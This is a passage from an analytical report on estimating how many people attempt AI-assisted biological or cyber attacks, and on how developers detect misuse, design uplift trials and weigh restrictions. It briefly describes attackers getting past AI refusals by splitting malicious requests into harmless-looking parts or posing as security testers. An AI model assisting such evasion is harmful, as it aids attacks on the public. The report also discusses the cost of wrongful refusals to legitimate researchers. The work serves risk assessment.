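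The evidence for ranking PhDs first is fairly weak. Survey respondents thought PhDs were about 100 times as likely to try as people without their training. Righetti argues that PhDs are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed, which could make them more willing to start, but the reviewers were divided about the ranking. The errors may also differ across tiers, because a working biologist can give a respectable reason for owning laboratory equipment, so the authorities may be less likely to notice a specialist's attempt than a novice's.

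There are also too few PhDs to determine their rate of intent from past cases. Over 30 years, 150,000 PhDs add up to 4.5 million person-years, so Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million person-years implies between one and two attempts. One known case would give a rate of 0.2, and two would give 0.4. Even perfect records showing no cases would be compatible with any rate up to about 0.7. In Righetti's simulations, uncertainty about the PhDs' intent rate and the death toll of the worst epidemics accounts for much of the width of the risk estimate without AI.

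There is even less reason to think science graduates are more likely than everyone else to attempt mass harm. Righetti's central rates for the two groups differ by a factor of three, but the ranges are identical. The database could support a larger difference or none, depending on what the attackers studied. If half of the 13 people had science degrees, as Righetti writes in the main text, then science graduates were about ten times as likely to try as the 200 million others. But in the appendix, Righetti says only that half had an undergraduate education. Science degrees make up about a fifth of American bachelor's degrees. If that share holds worldwide and the attackers studied a typical mix of subjects, science graduates and everyone else were about equally likely to try.

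The estimates are more reliable for ranking the tiers by total attempts. At Righetti's rates, PhDs would make one attempt every 22 years, graduates 0.6 a year and everyone else two a year. There are about 130 graduates for every PhD, so a PhD would have to be 130 times as likely as a graduate to try for the two groups to make equal numbers of attempts. Righetti's ratio is ten and the survey's is about 100, so both fall short. An assessor who doubts every rate in the model can still be fairly confident that most attempts would come from people without specialist training, though most of those attempts would fail without help.

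## Who holds evidence about intent

A better estimate of the intent rate requires evidence about attempts that never become public, and no single group sees all the evidence. Police and intelligence agencies investigate suspects, AI developers can read much of what people ask their models, government AI institutes test the models, and academic researchers study cases that reach court.

### Police and intelligence agencies

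Agencies can learn of a plot long before an attack. Informants, intercepted messages, suspicious purchases and house searches may reveal what a person wanted as well as what he did. Agencies can therefore find attempts that last only a month or so, which journalists would usually have no reason to report. But they can still miss someone who works alone, tells nobody and gives up. Their findings also depend on where they look, so an agency that assigns most of its staff to one movement will tend to find plots by that movement's members.

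Those who hold evidence about intent publish little of it, because details could expose informants or warn suspects. The public mostly sees prosecutions and general warnings. Outsiders therefore can't check expert estimates, such as the one for ricin, that may draw on secret cases.

Agencies publish much more about cybercrime, because victims report it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) used such reports to check whether AI had increased phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. These figures are old and don't show how many phishers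 used AI, but they measure attacks independently of AI developers. Biological attacks are too rare for a similar check.

### How developers identify misuse

A developer may see requests from people the police have never heard of. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The tools include classifiers, programs that check for signs of prohibited use. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is responsible, and ban the accounts.

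A company can ban a user for breaking its rules without finding that he wanted to hurt people. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes two researchers who used Claude models to study toxins and venoms. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't offered.

Intent is hard to judge from requests alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour. One Russian-speaking user was refused when he asked directly for malicious software, so he asked for components that were harmless in themselves. OpenAI linked him to criminal groups partly because evidence of the work appeared in a Telegram channel for such groups. He also kept returning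 to the same code, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

Anthropic's best-known espionage case, GTG-1002, shows how attackers can disguise their intent. The operators, whom Anthropic suspected of working for a state, connected Claude to hacking tools and had it attack government and infrastructure targets in several countries. When Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025, it said they had posed as employees of a legitimate security company testing defences. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group Anthropic's maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users used a similar number. It stood out because it had Claude link many stages of an attack with little human help.

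The case is strong evidence that a capable, persistent group chose a commercial AI model for espionage. But it adds only one group to a count of threat actors, and that group wanted information, not mass casualties.

### Whether the threat reports give a rate

Calculating a per-user rate of attempted misuse requires knowing how many people tried and how many users there were in total. AI companies' threat reports give part of the first number but not the second. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Google's threat intelligence staff reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models.

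Guru and colleagues analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones with enough detail to classify. Those 832 accounts would be about 83 per million users if Claude had 10 million users, and about 8 per million if it had 100 million. Both user totals are hypothetical, and the published figures don't show which is closer.

The same study found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This doesn't show that more people wanted to attack, because the score combines clarity of intent with technical skill, how much the model could help and the likely damage. A user could score higher by using a more automated tool without being any more malicious. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

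OpenAI comes closest to comparing harmful and legitimate use. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out, but the estimate doesn't include how many people do either.

Evidence on biological misuse is thinner. Anthropic's September report describes five cases, and Anthropic says it knows of no company that had previously published evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its platform. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

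These figures can't be counted as attempts in Righetti's model, because Anthropic has not established the required intent. They also cover a different population, since the model excludes state programmes. Anthropic could help more by publishing how many users openly say they want to cause mass death and ask for assistance. Many might be joking, but the number who persisted after a refusal would still be informative.

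### Who is missing and who is counted wrongly

Developers probably find careless threat actors more easily than careful ones. Anthropic notes that openly malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated actor. In one cyber case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into smaller tasks.

A state can even hide the purpose of the work from its own scientists. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a scientist used an AI model today, investigators might find no harmful intent in his conversations because he had none.

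Developers' records, like those of the police, may therefore make specialists seem less likely to attempt an attack than they are.

Other errors make harmful intent look too common. Novelists, curious teenagers and security testers may ask the same questions as attackers. One attacker can also appear as many users. A Russian-speaking malware developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation and then abandoned the account, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025).

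Many users can also appear as one. Anthropic found one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. It reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If one of those customers had been planning an attack, neither the customer nor Anthropic would have known that he was a Claude user. Counting accounts could therefore give the wrong number of both attackers and users.

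Banned users often return or go elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and later changed the service to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. If each developer counted such users on its own, some would be counted several times.

Anthropic says the platform also used a service that doesn't retain customers' conversations, so there was less to investigate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave no record with the developer. One China-based user whom Anthropic banned for military work had also been running another model on an internal network.

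Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn in *The PPOu Framework* that any analysis of detected cases will be biased if undetected cases differ systematically from them. Collecting more cases in the same way would not remove this bias, because a developer could double the number of careless novices in its records and still know little about careful specialists.

### Why most alarms are false when intent is rare

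Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if very few users intend harm. Let *r* be the share of users with harmful intent, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent users it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged user intends harm is

*sr* / [*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and its detector flags 99% of those who intend harm and 0.1% of everyone else. Staff review every flagged account, and they confirm 95% of the real cases and mistakenly confirm 0.1% of the innocent ones. The table applies these invented figures to a rare kind of harmful intent and a more common one.

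| | Intent to cause mass death | Intent to commit cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Users with this intent | 10 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | About 10 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Share of flagged users who intend harm | 0.01% | 9% |
| Share after staff review | 9% | 99% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but only one in 10,000 people it flags for mass harm intends it. Staff review cuts the innocent cases from 100,000 to about 100, but they still outnumber the real ones by more than ten to one. The actual result could be worse, because the innocent people left after the first stage would include working virologists, whose requests are the hardest to tell apart from an attacker's.

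The number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether harmful intent is becoming more common. If the number of would-be mass killers doubled from 10 to 20, the detector would add about ten people to the 100,000 it already flags. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because more biologists had started using the service, it would flag 10,000 more. Developers would need to publish the results of their investigations, not just the number of alarms.

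Such a detector can still be useful for preventing attacks. A developer might reasonably review 100,000 flagged accounts to find ten would-be killers, provided it didn't treat all the flagged users as suspects. But the number of flagged accounts is a poor estimate of how many people intend harm.

### What government AI institutes can add

Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, mainly study what models can do. Developers may give them models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed. As part of government, they may also be able to consult intelligence agencies. But they don't routinely see users' conversations, and their published work, mostly on capabilities and safeguards, provides little evidence of how many people want to cause harm.

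Institutes could help by testing how well developers detect misuse. In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. An institute could stage 50 realistic attempts without telling the staff who monitor accounts. If the developer caught 20, its detection rate would be about 40%, so 20 detected real cases would suggest about 50 in total. This estimate would be accurate only if the staged attempts were as well hidden as the real ones, but it would be better than assuming that the developer catches every case.

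### What court cases can establish

Researchers who use court records have fewer cases but often know much more about each one. Prosecutors may set out a suspect's beliefs, purchases, messages and actions in order. Other researchers can read the same documents and challenge the interpretation. The records leave out plots that police never discover and plots they stop without bringing charges. If the attacker dies, there may be no trial.

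The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is one example. Guy Edward Bartkus, who believed that people should not be brought into existence, killed himself and injured four others. Federal agents later accused Daniel Park of supplying him with chemicals, and said in the complaint that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching explosives. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested the evidence.

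If the account is correct, someone with a hostile view of human life and a willingness to kill consulted an AI system. His beliefs resemble the hatred of humanity that Righetti considered a possible motive for starting an epidemic, but he bombed one building. This supports the view that extreme beliefs need not lead to an interest in biological weapons, though another person with the same beliefs might choose differently.

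The chat records can't show whether Bartkus would have failed without AI. To estimate uplift, investigators would need to know what else he had read, what help he received from other people, and whether the AI's answers changed what he did. Investigators also can't establish a rate from one case. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, observing one gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number, a more than 200-fold range even if no cases are hidden.

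Court cases are nevertheless valuable because they can connect a person's conversations with his actions. AI developers often can't see what people do after leaving the service. OpenAI, for example, says it couldn't independently verify what the Russian-speaking malware developer did elsewhere. With enough cases, researchers could learn which requests tend to come before an attack. To learn how often such requests lead to an attack, they would also need records of people who made them but didn't carry one out.

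### Sharing the evidence

These organisations already share some evidence with each other. Anthropic says it shared its findings about the virologists' platform with government authorities and affected AI companies. OpenAI used an earlier Anthropic disclosure to link an influence campaign to a group it had already disrupted. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

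Governments also pass information to developers. Intelligence partners alert Anthropic to some suspicious activity, and authorities can request data about particular users. Anthropic publishes reports on these requests every six months, but a request shows only that investigators were interested in a user and doesn't establish that the user was guilty.

American law allows some disclosures more readily than others. The Stored Communications Act lets covered providers voluntarily give the authorities the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A bomb threat fits this exception better than a vague biological project that might take a year. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks, such as malicious web addresses. A worrying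 conversation about a biological virus is a different kind of evidence and contains more private information.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic didn't name the scientists' institutions and countries or the biological agents involved, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but it leaves readers unable to judge how suspicious the research was. Agencies may also be unable to tell a developer whether someone it reported proved dangerous, so the developer doesn't learn which of its suspicions were correct.

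These arrangements help investigators find particular people. A better estimate of the intent rate would also require developers to share comparable totals for the people they investigated, those they cleared and those they believed had tried to cause serious harm.

Suppose two developers separately identify 200 and 150 threat actors who use both their services, and 30 people appear on both lists. If being caught by one developer doesn't affect the chance of being caught by the other, the total number of such actors is about 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000. If the developers exchange tips, more people appear on both lists and the estimate becomes too low. It also leaves out people who use only open-weight models. But this rough method would still give some idea of how many threat actors both developers had missed.

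A government could also publish a range for the intent rate in each skill tier without revealing the cases behind it, much as nuclear regulators do with a design basis threat. AI developers would have to trust the government's judgement, but they could all use the same range.

### The developer's conflict of interest

Without such a range, a developer that weights threat actors by intent has to estimate the rate of harmful intent itself, and that estimate affects whether it can release its product. The developer could cite published research for either end of Righetti's range for science graduates. At the lower end, the expected harm from graduates would be a hundred times smaller than at the upper end, and the case for costly safeguards would be much weaker.

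Goldstein and Sastry, one of whom worked at OpenAI, warn that commercial pressure may lead AI companies to test their models less thoroughly, and that employees may play down risks. Estimates of intent are even more vulnerable to this pressure because they are harder for outsiders to check. An outside laboratory with access to the model can repeat a capability test, but it can't search users' private conversations for people with harmful intent whom the company overlooked.

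Developers can also benefit from making misuse look common. Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. That may be right, but a company that controls access to its models can run such programmes more easily than one that publishes its weights. The same threat report accuses several of Anthropic's Chinese competitors of copying its models.

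Companies also choose which cases to publicise. Anthropic says its September cases are notable and novel rather than typical. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is about campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself, although most of the posts OpenAI identified attracted little or no attention. Readers can't tell from a company's chosen examples how common each kind of misuse is, even if every case is genuine.

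If an assessment assumes a fully determined attacker, the developer can't excuse a dangerous test result by claiming that few people would exploit it. The developer could still design an easy test, but outsiders are more likely to notice that. An intent-weighted assessment would need a similar safeguard, such as an independent body that sets the assumed rate of harmful intent and can inspect developers' records.

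## How persistence and easier means change the number of attempts

Even if an independent body set an intent rate using secret records, the rate would not stay fixed. In Righetti's model, the rate covers people who put in at least a month of effort, most of whom would give up long before they had a real chance of success. An AI system can change how far these people get before they stop, and it may also change how many start.

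### How long people keep trying

Righetti models persistence by assuming that half of the remaining people drop out each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% continue to three months, 16% to six, 8% to twelve and 4% to twenty-four. The share still trying after *m* months is therefore roughly 1/*m*. The curve stops at two years because a science graduate who spent longer learning laboratory biology could take a doctorate instead, which would put them in another skill tier.

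On this curve, half of all attempts end within two months, but the longer someone has lasted, the longer he is likely to continue. After one month he has an even chance of lasting another month, and after a year he has an even chance of lasting another year. If everyone still going stops at two years, the 8% who last at least a year put in about 40% of all the months worked.

The table compares the curve with the evidence behind it. Each figure is the share of people still trying.

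| Source | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's curve (90% range) | 32% (20–60%) | 16% (7–40%) | 8% (2–30%) | 4% (1–20%) |
| Survey medians, main text | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Survey medians, appendix | 50% | 20–25% | 8% | – |
| 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots | Over 46% | Over 38% | Over 23% | Over 8% |
| 14 plots by lone attackers | Over 67% | Over 33% | Over 7% | Over 7% |
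| People in dieting trials | Under 71% | Under 44% | – | – |

The survey was run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The main text and appendix of Righetti's report give different medians for it, and the gap is widest at three months. Rose Hadshar read public accounts of the plots in both sets and judged how many months each took. Righetti treats her figures as minimums because many of the plots ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued. The data on dieters serve only to check that the curve resembles how people generally persist at difficult things.

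Righetti also used a dataset of lone attackers' preparations. About half of them did something comparable to training with firearms for the attack, and about a quarter did something comparable to raising money for it. This evidence is weaker than it looks on a graph because Righetti guessed how many months of effort each activity represented.

The recorded plots lasted longer than the curve predicts, but databases tend to miss plots that people abandon early. On the other hand, people who choose a biological weapon may be unusually committed. Righetti cites research suggesting that the more autonomous lone attackers plan longer and seek more destructive weapons.

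American research led by Brent Smith found much longer planning times. Righetti quotes its 2015 finding that lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days (just over five years) between their first preparatory act and their arrest. About 80% went more than a year before arrest. Members of terrorist groups averaged 370 days, and half went more than a year.

These figures measure the time until arrest, and a person might do very little in most of those months, so they do not show that 80% of people who start an attack will work on it for a year. They also come from people the authorities identified. Smith's research group uses the American Terrorism Study database, which, according to *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, covers "officially designated" federal terrorism cases from 1980 to October 2016. A related study, *The Terrorists' Planning Cycle* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts,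 2017), examined what terrorists did before 409 planned or completed incidents. The planned incidents include some plots that failed, but each case still requires an identifiable incident.

Selection would have to be strong to reconcile the two sets of figures. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people start and Righetti's curve is right, so 80 last a year and 920 do not. For 80% of the recorded cases to be long ones, a person who lasted a year would have to be 46 times as likely to enter the record as one who gave up sooner. That is a large factor, but not an absurd one if people who give up early rarely commit a federal crime. Counting idle months as effort could also explain part of the gap. If the curve is wrong, it is more likely than these records to understate persistence.

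The curve is the same for all three skill tiers. Survey respondents expected only minor differences between experts and non-experts, but Righetti notes that PhDs who expect to succeed might be willing to try more often.

### What a fully determined attacker hides

Survey respondents also estimated a science graduate's chance of laboratory success by time spent working. The median answers were 0.8% for someone who works for three months, 3.5% for six months and 7% for twelve. An assessor who assumes full determination would use the 7% figure, but few people persist that long, and the average over all attempts is about 1%.

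Suppose an AI system let people reach the twelve-month success rate in three months, without raising that rate. The table combines the survey's success rates with Righetti's persistence curve. It assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months, and that people who stop partway through a period have only the success rate reached by the start of that period.

| How long the attempt lasts | Share of attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI |
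|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| **All attempts** | **100%** | **0.97%** | **2.24%** |

Overall success more than doubles, but an assessor who looked only at people working for a full year would find no gain. As in the invented example of the graduates' short and long attempts, assuming full persistence overstates the chance of success but understates uplift.

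The hidden gain is proportionally larger when people give up sooner, and there would be none if nobody ever gave up. At the low end of Righetti's range for persistence, overall success would rise from 0.4% to 1.4%, more than threefold. At the high end, it would rise from 2.6% to 4.2%, or 1.6-fold.

In this example, raising the graduates' success rate from 1% to 2.2% would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, if the rest of Righetti's inputs stayed the same. Still, a developer whose thresholds depend on uplift would want to know that the success rate had more than doubled. People can make the same mistake without running a test, by arguing that a determined person could have found the information anyway. Even if that is true, the AI system may still help the much larger number of people who would have stopped looking.

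Righetti gives a simpler example of why speed matters. Ten people are willing to work for one month, and two of them would continue for three. Without AI, one month allows one try with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three tries with a 50% chance of at least one success. (Three independent tries at 10% would give only 27%, so the example assumes that people learn from failure.) The expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI allows three tries in a month, all ten people have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five. If all ten were willing to work for three months, the expected number would be five with or without AI.

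A short test can also miss help that only benefits people who persist. Suppose AI doubled the success rate of people who worked for a year, from 7% to 14%, but did nothing for anyone who stopped earlier. A three-month trial would show no effect, even though overall success would rise from about 1% to 1.5%. Righetti thinks this kind of help matters less for novices, because most of them would stop earlier. To raise their average success substantially, an AI system would have to help people who give up after three to six months.

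All these calculations hold persistence fixed, which may be wrong. People often give up because they are stuck, and an AI system that gets them past an obstacle gives them a reason to carry on. If the system raised the share who reached three months from 32% to 48%, overall success in the illustration would be 3.4% instead of 2.2%.

Faster work could also add people whom the intent rate leaves out. If the 1/*m* rule held for periods shorter than a month, twice as many people would work for two weeks as for a month, and four times as many would work for one week. Righetti doesn't extend the curve that far, and doing so would matter little for viruses, because the laboratory work alone takes at least a month. Cyberattacks have no such minimum, so if an AI agent can finish one in an afternoon, an assessor has to count people who would spend only an afternoon on it.

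### Whether easier means attract more people

People may also be more willing to start something that looks easier. Righetti compares a person who expects to spend a year for a 1% chance of success with one who expects to spend three months for a 20% chance. The second person seems more likely to try. For this reason, the model doubles the intent rates for science graduates and people without science degrees.

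The doubling, which raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.8% to 1.4%, is a judgement, and the result is sensitive to it. If the two intent rates rise by a factor of *k*, the yearly chance is approximately

0.24% + 0.57% × *k*

The first term is the contribution from PhDs. A fivefold rise in intent would give about 3% a year.

The response could be stronger, judging by other numbers in the model. Without AI, PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and 10 times as likely to try. If the whole difference in intent came from the difference in feasibility, and the same relationship held over time, the elevenfold improvement that the model assumes in graduates' chances of success would make them about six times as likely to try. Treating people without science degrees in the same way would bring the yearly chance of an epidemic to nearly 4%. But PhDs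 may be more likely to try for other reasons, such as knowing that such an attack is possible, so this is better read as a high estimate.

Historical evidence on how difficulty affects the number of attempts comes mostly from people who found a weapon too hard to make. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made the nerve gas sarin instead. Righetti suggests many people are unwilling to spend long on biological weapons because they could use something simpler, such as conventional explosives. Lone attackers' general preference for simple plots is consistent with this. If difficulty turned these people away from biological weapons, making the weapons easier to produce should bring some of them back.

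The choices of al-Qaeda and Islamic State are more ambiguous. An AI system could make contagious weapons easier for such groups to produce, but it would not remove the risk of killing their own supporters.

Aum wanted mass death both before and after it gave up on anthrax, so its switch to sarin is also evidence about the choice of weapon rather than the wish to kill. Righetti's intent rate counts only people who try to start an epidemic. If that became easier, the rate could rise because people who would otherwise have used guns or bombs tried it instead, even if no one became more violent.

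Most people who switched would fail. With Righetti's inputs for graduates with AI, about one attempt in 140 would cause an epidemic. The failed attempts might even save lives, because those attackers would have spent their time on them instead of on a conventional attack. But at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the average is about 18,000 deaths per attempt, far more than lone attackers kill with conventional weapons. So diverting existing attackers would raise expected deaths even if the total number of violent people stayed the same.

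Attempts may rise less sharply, partly because easier biology would not tempt terrorists whose political aims an epidemic would harm. One of Righetti's reviewers considered raising the intent rates but decided it was "too speculative", and two others made the same point. But another reviewer thought attempts would become more likely in every tier, with the largest rise among science graduates.

New recruits might also be less capable than the people already trying. Someone who starts only because the work looks easy may stop when it turns out to be hard. Righetti's model assigns new recruits the same success rate as everyone else in their tier. Under that assumption, doubling the number of graduates and others who try would bring the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1.4%. If the new recruits succeeded half as often, the chance would be about 1.1%.

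Whether people start an attempt also depends on what they believe an AI system can do, and they may be wrong. Heavy publicity about a model's biological skills could encourage attempts even if trials found no uplift. A model that gave real help might attract nobody new until people heard about it. Developers' warnings and test results could therefore affect the intent rate, though nobody has measured how much.

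One way to study how easier means affect the number of attempts would be to check whether attempts became more common as biology became easier. Laboratory methods have become simpler since the 1990s, and there are far more instructional videos and courses. But the database that Righetti used contains only 13 relevant cases in about 30 years. If the rate had doubled halfway through, we would expect about four cases in the first half and nine in the second. A constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time by chance. The public record is therefore too small to reveal a doubling, and we can't tell from it whether Righetti was right to assume one.

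The evidence from cybercrime is also mixed, even though criminals who want money have an obvious reason to attempt more attacks when attacks become easier. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that phishing complaints to the FBI did not rise notably in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. However, the AI tools of 2023 were much weaker than today's.

Easier means plausibly attract more attempts, and assuming no increase seems harder to defend than assuming a modest one. The evidence does not support a particular size of increase. An assessor could report the result for no increase, a doubling and a fivefold rise in attempts, which in this model gives roughly 0.8%, 1.4% and 3% a year.

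### Tests with several levels of effort

A test can measure how success changes with effort, though not how many people want to cause an epidemic. The trial that Righetti uses to define the laboratory threshold has a single deadline. A hundred science graduates get basic laboratory access, $100,000 to spend, three months to produce a virus about as complex as influenza, and a financial incentive to succeed. They can all use the internet, but one group has the best current AI models without refusals, while the other has only models of roughly 2023 standard.

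The result would show what AI adds for people who work for three months. It would provide little evidence about the 68% who, on Righetti's curve, would stop earlier, or about how much further the rest might get. A better design would measure success at several points, such as one, three, six and twelve months. Researchers could do this with one group by running a long trial and recording when each person completes each stage. But people with a year to finish may work more slowly than people with three months, so the researchers could randomly assign different deadlines or pay more for finishing early.

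Testing several deadlines requires many participants, because success is rare. If 1% of graduates succeeded without AI and 11% with it, a trial would need at least 85 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Righetti's hundred participants, split evenly, would be too few even for one deadline. Measuring intermediate stages gives more information for the same money, because more people complete them. Researchers should also record hours worked, because three months of evenings is less work than three months full-time.

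Researchers who compare groups working with and without AI should record when and why people drop out. Paid volunteers' dropout rates can't show how long a real attacker would persist, but a difference between the groups would suggest that AI affects persistence. The main analysis should include everyone who started. Suppose each group has 100 people, and AI keeps weaker participants going, some of whom succeed. Without AI, 40 stay to the end and 10 succeed. With AI, 70 stay and 14 succeed. The success rate among those who stayed falls from 25% to 20%, so AI appears to make people worse at the task, but the rate among everyone who started rises from 10% to 14%.

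Researchers could get indirect evidence on whether easier means attract people by offering volunteers a difficult but harmless unpaid project, giving a random half access to AI, and counting how many start and how long they last. The volunteers would differ greatly from terrorists, but if AI had little effect on how many started, that would be some reason to doubt that it has a large effect on the number of attempted attacks.

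Measuring several levels of effort takes far fewer resources in automated cyber tests, where the computing budget or number of tries stands in for persistence. An evaluator can run the same tasks at each level and report all the results.

Zhang recommends that evaluators specify the attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Evaluators should also set deadlines and budgets in advance, so that a developer cannot run the test at several lengths and publish only the one at which AI helped least. If the published results list success by time spent, readers who think Righetti's persistence curve falls too quickly can recalculate the average with one they find more plausible, without repeating the experiment.

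## Setting restrictions when the intent rate is uncertain

A developer with good test results still has to decide how much legitimate use to give up to prevent misuse. The intent rate affects how much harm a restriction prevents. The burden on legitimate users is a separate question, and developers' policies contain much less about it.

### What restrictions cost

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile a report on the safeguards for a model that crosses a capability threshold. The report covers how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. The listed contents don't include the research or security work that the safeguards would block, but OpenAI does ask its internal advisers to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

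Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to measure before trusting a restricted release, including how often identity checks accept people they should reject and how often users evade monitoring. They do not include how often the checks turn away legitimate users.

The Next Web's estimate of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, mentioned earlier, is a published figure for the company's computing costs. It doesn't measure what a biologist loses when a model refuses a question.

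An invented example shows why that loss is hard to estimate. Suppose biologists and students ask an AI model a billion questions a year, and its filters wrongly refuse 0.5% of them. If each of those five million refusals wastes $10 worth of time, the total is $50 million a year. But suppose one refusal also delays a drug by a month, and the drug will save 10,000 lives a year. About 830 people then die whom the drug would have saved. At $8.75 million per life, the US government figure that Righetti uses, the delay costs more than $7 billion. The number of refusals may therefore matter much less than whether any of them delays important work.

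An average refusal rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. If a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of a billion legitimate questions, and virologists ask 1% of the questions but receive half of those refusals, the model refuses a quarter of the virologists' questions.

In computer security, the same capability often helps both attackers and defenders. Anterola and colleagues cite an AI-based project, TitanCA, that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. An attacker could exploit such flaws, but the software's maintainers could also fix them.

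Anterola and colleagues' own estimate of AI-added cyber harm leaves out the benefit of defensive AI. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Roughly 73% of that comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders' use of AI cancelled three-quarters of the low-skill harm, the total would fall by $37 billion, to about $31 billion. A restriction that also kept AI from those defenders would lose that $37 billion benefit. Three-quarters is only one of several values they try, but it shows that the cost of restricting a model can be comparable to the harm.

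### The break-even intent rate

The break-even intent rate is the rate at which the harm a restriction prevents equals what the restriction costs. For a single skill tier, it is

**break-even intent rate = C / (s × N × Δp × h)**

where C is the yearly cost of the restriction, s is the share of AI-added harm that it prevents, N is the number of people in the tier in millions, Δp is the amount by which AI raises the conditional success rate, and h is the average harm per success. If the true intent rate is above this figure, the restriction is worth its cost.

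Most of the values for science graduates can come from Righetti's model. There are 20 million graduates, and AI raises their laboratory success rate by ten percentage points. A third of those who succeed in the laboratory also manage the practical side of an attack, so Δp is 3.3 percentage points. Each successful attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average, which makes h about $4.4 trillion.

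This comparison has to use invented figures for each restriction's cost and effectiveness. Suppose a targeted safeguard, such as a filter on a few dangerous topics, costs society $5 billion a year and prevents 80% of the added harm. It breaks even at an intent rate of about 0.002 attempts per million graduates per year, or one attempt every 23 years. A broad restriction, which keeps most people from using the model for advanced biology, costs $90 billion a year and prevents 95% of the added harm. It breaks even at about 0.03 attempts per million graduates per year, or two attempts every three years.

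Righetti's central estimate for graduates is also 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The targeted safeguard is worthwhile throughout that range, though some of the estimates discussed earlier fall below it. Whether the broad restriction is worthwhile depends on whether the central estimate is too high or too low.

Any capability threshold implies a break-even rate, even if the developer never calculates one. Suppose a developer adopts the targeted safeguard only when a trial shows a gain of at least ten points in laboratory success. This policy is best only if the graduates' intent rate is about 0.002 per million. At a rate of 0.02 per million, the developer should act at a one-point gain, and at 0.001 it should wait for a gain of about twenty points. The developer may have chosen ten points for another reason, such as that being the smallest gain an affordable trial can detect, but the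 choice has the same consequences.

The break-even rate would be lower if the calculation also included harms other than deaths, the other two skill tiers, and new attackers attracted by easier biology.

The availability of other models has the opposite effect. If four in five of the people the targeted safeguard would stop can switch to an equally capable model, the safeguard prevents only 16% of the harm, and its break-even rate rises fivefold to about 0.01. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stricter than the other developer's.

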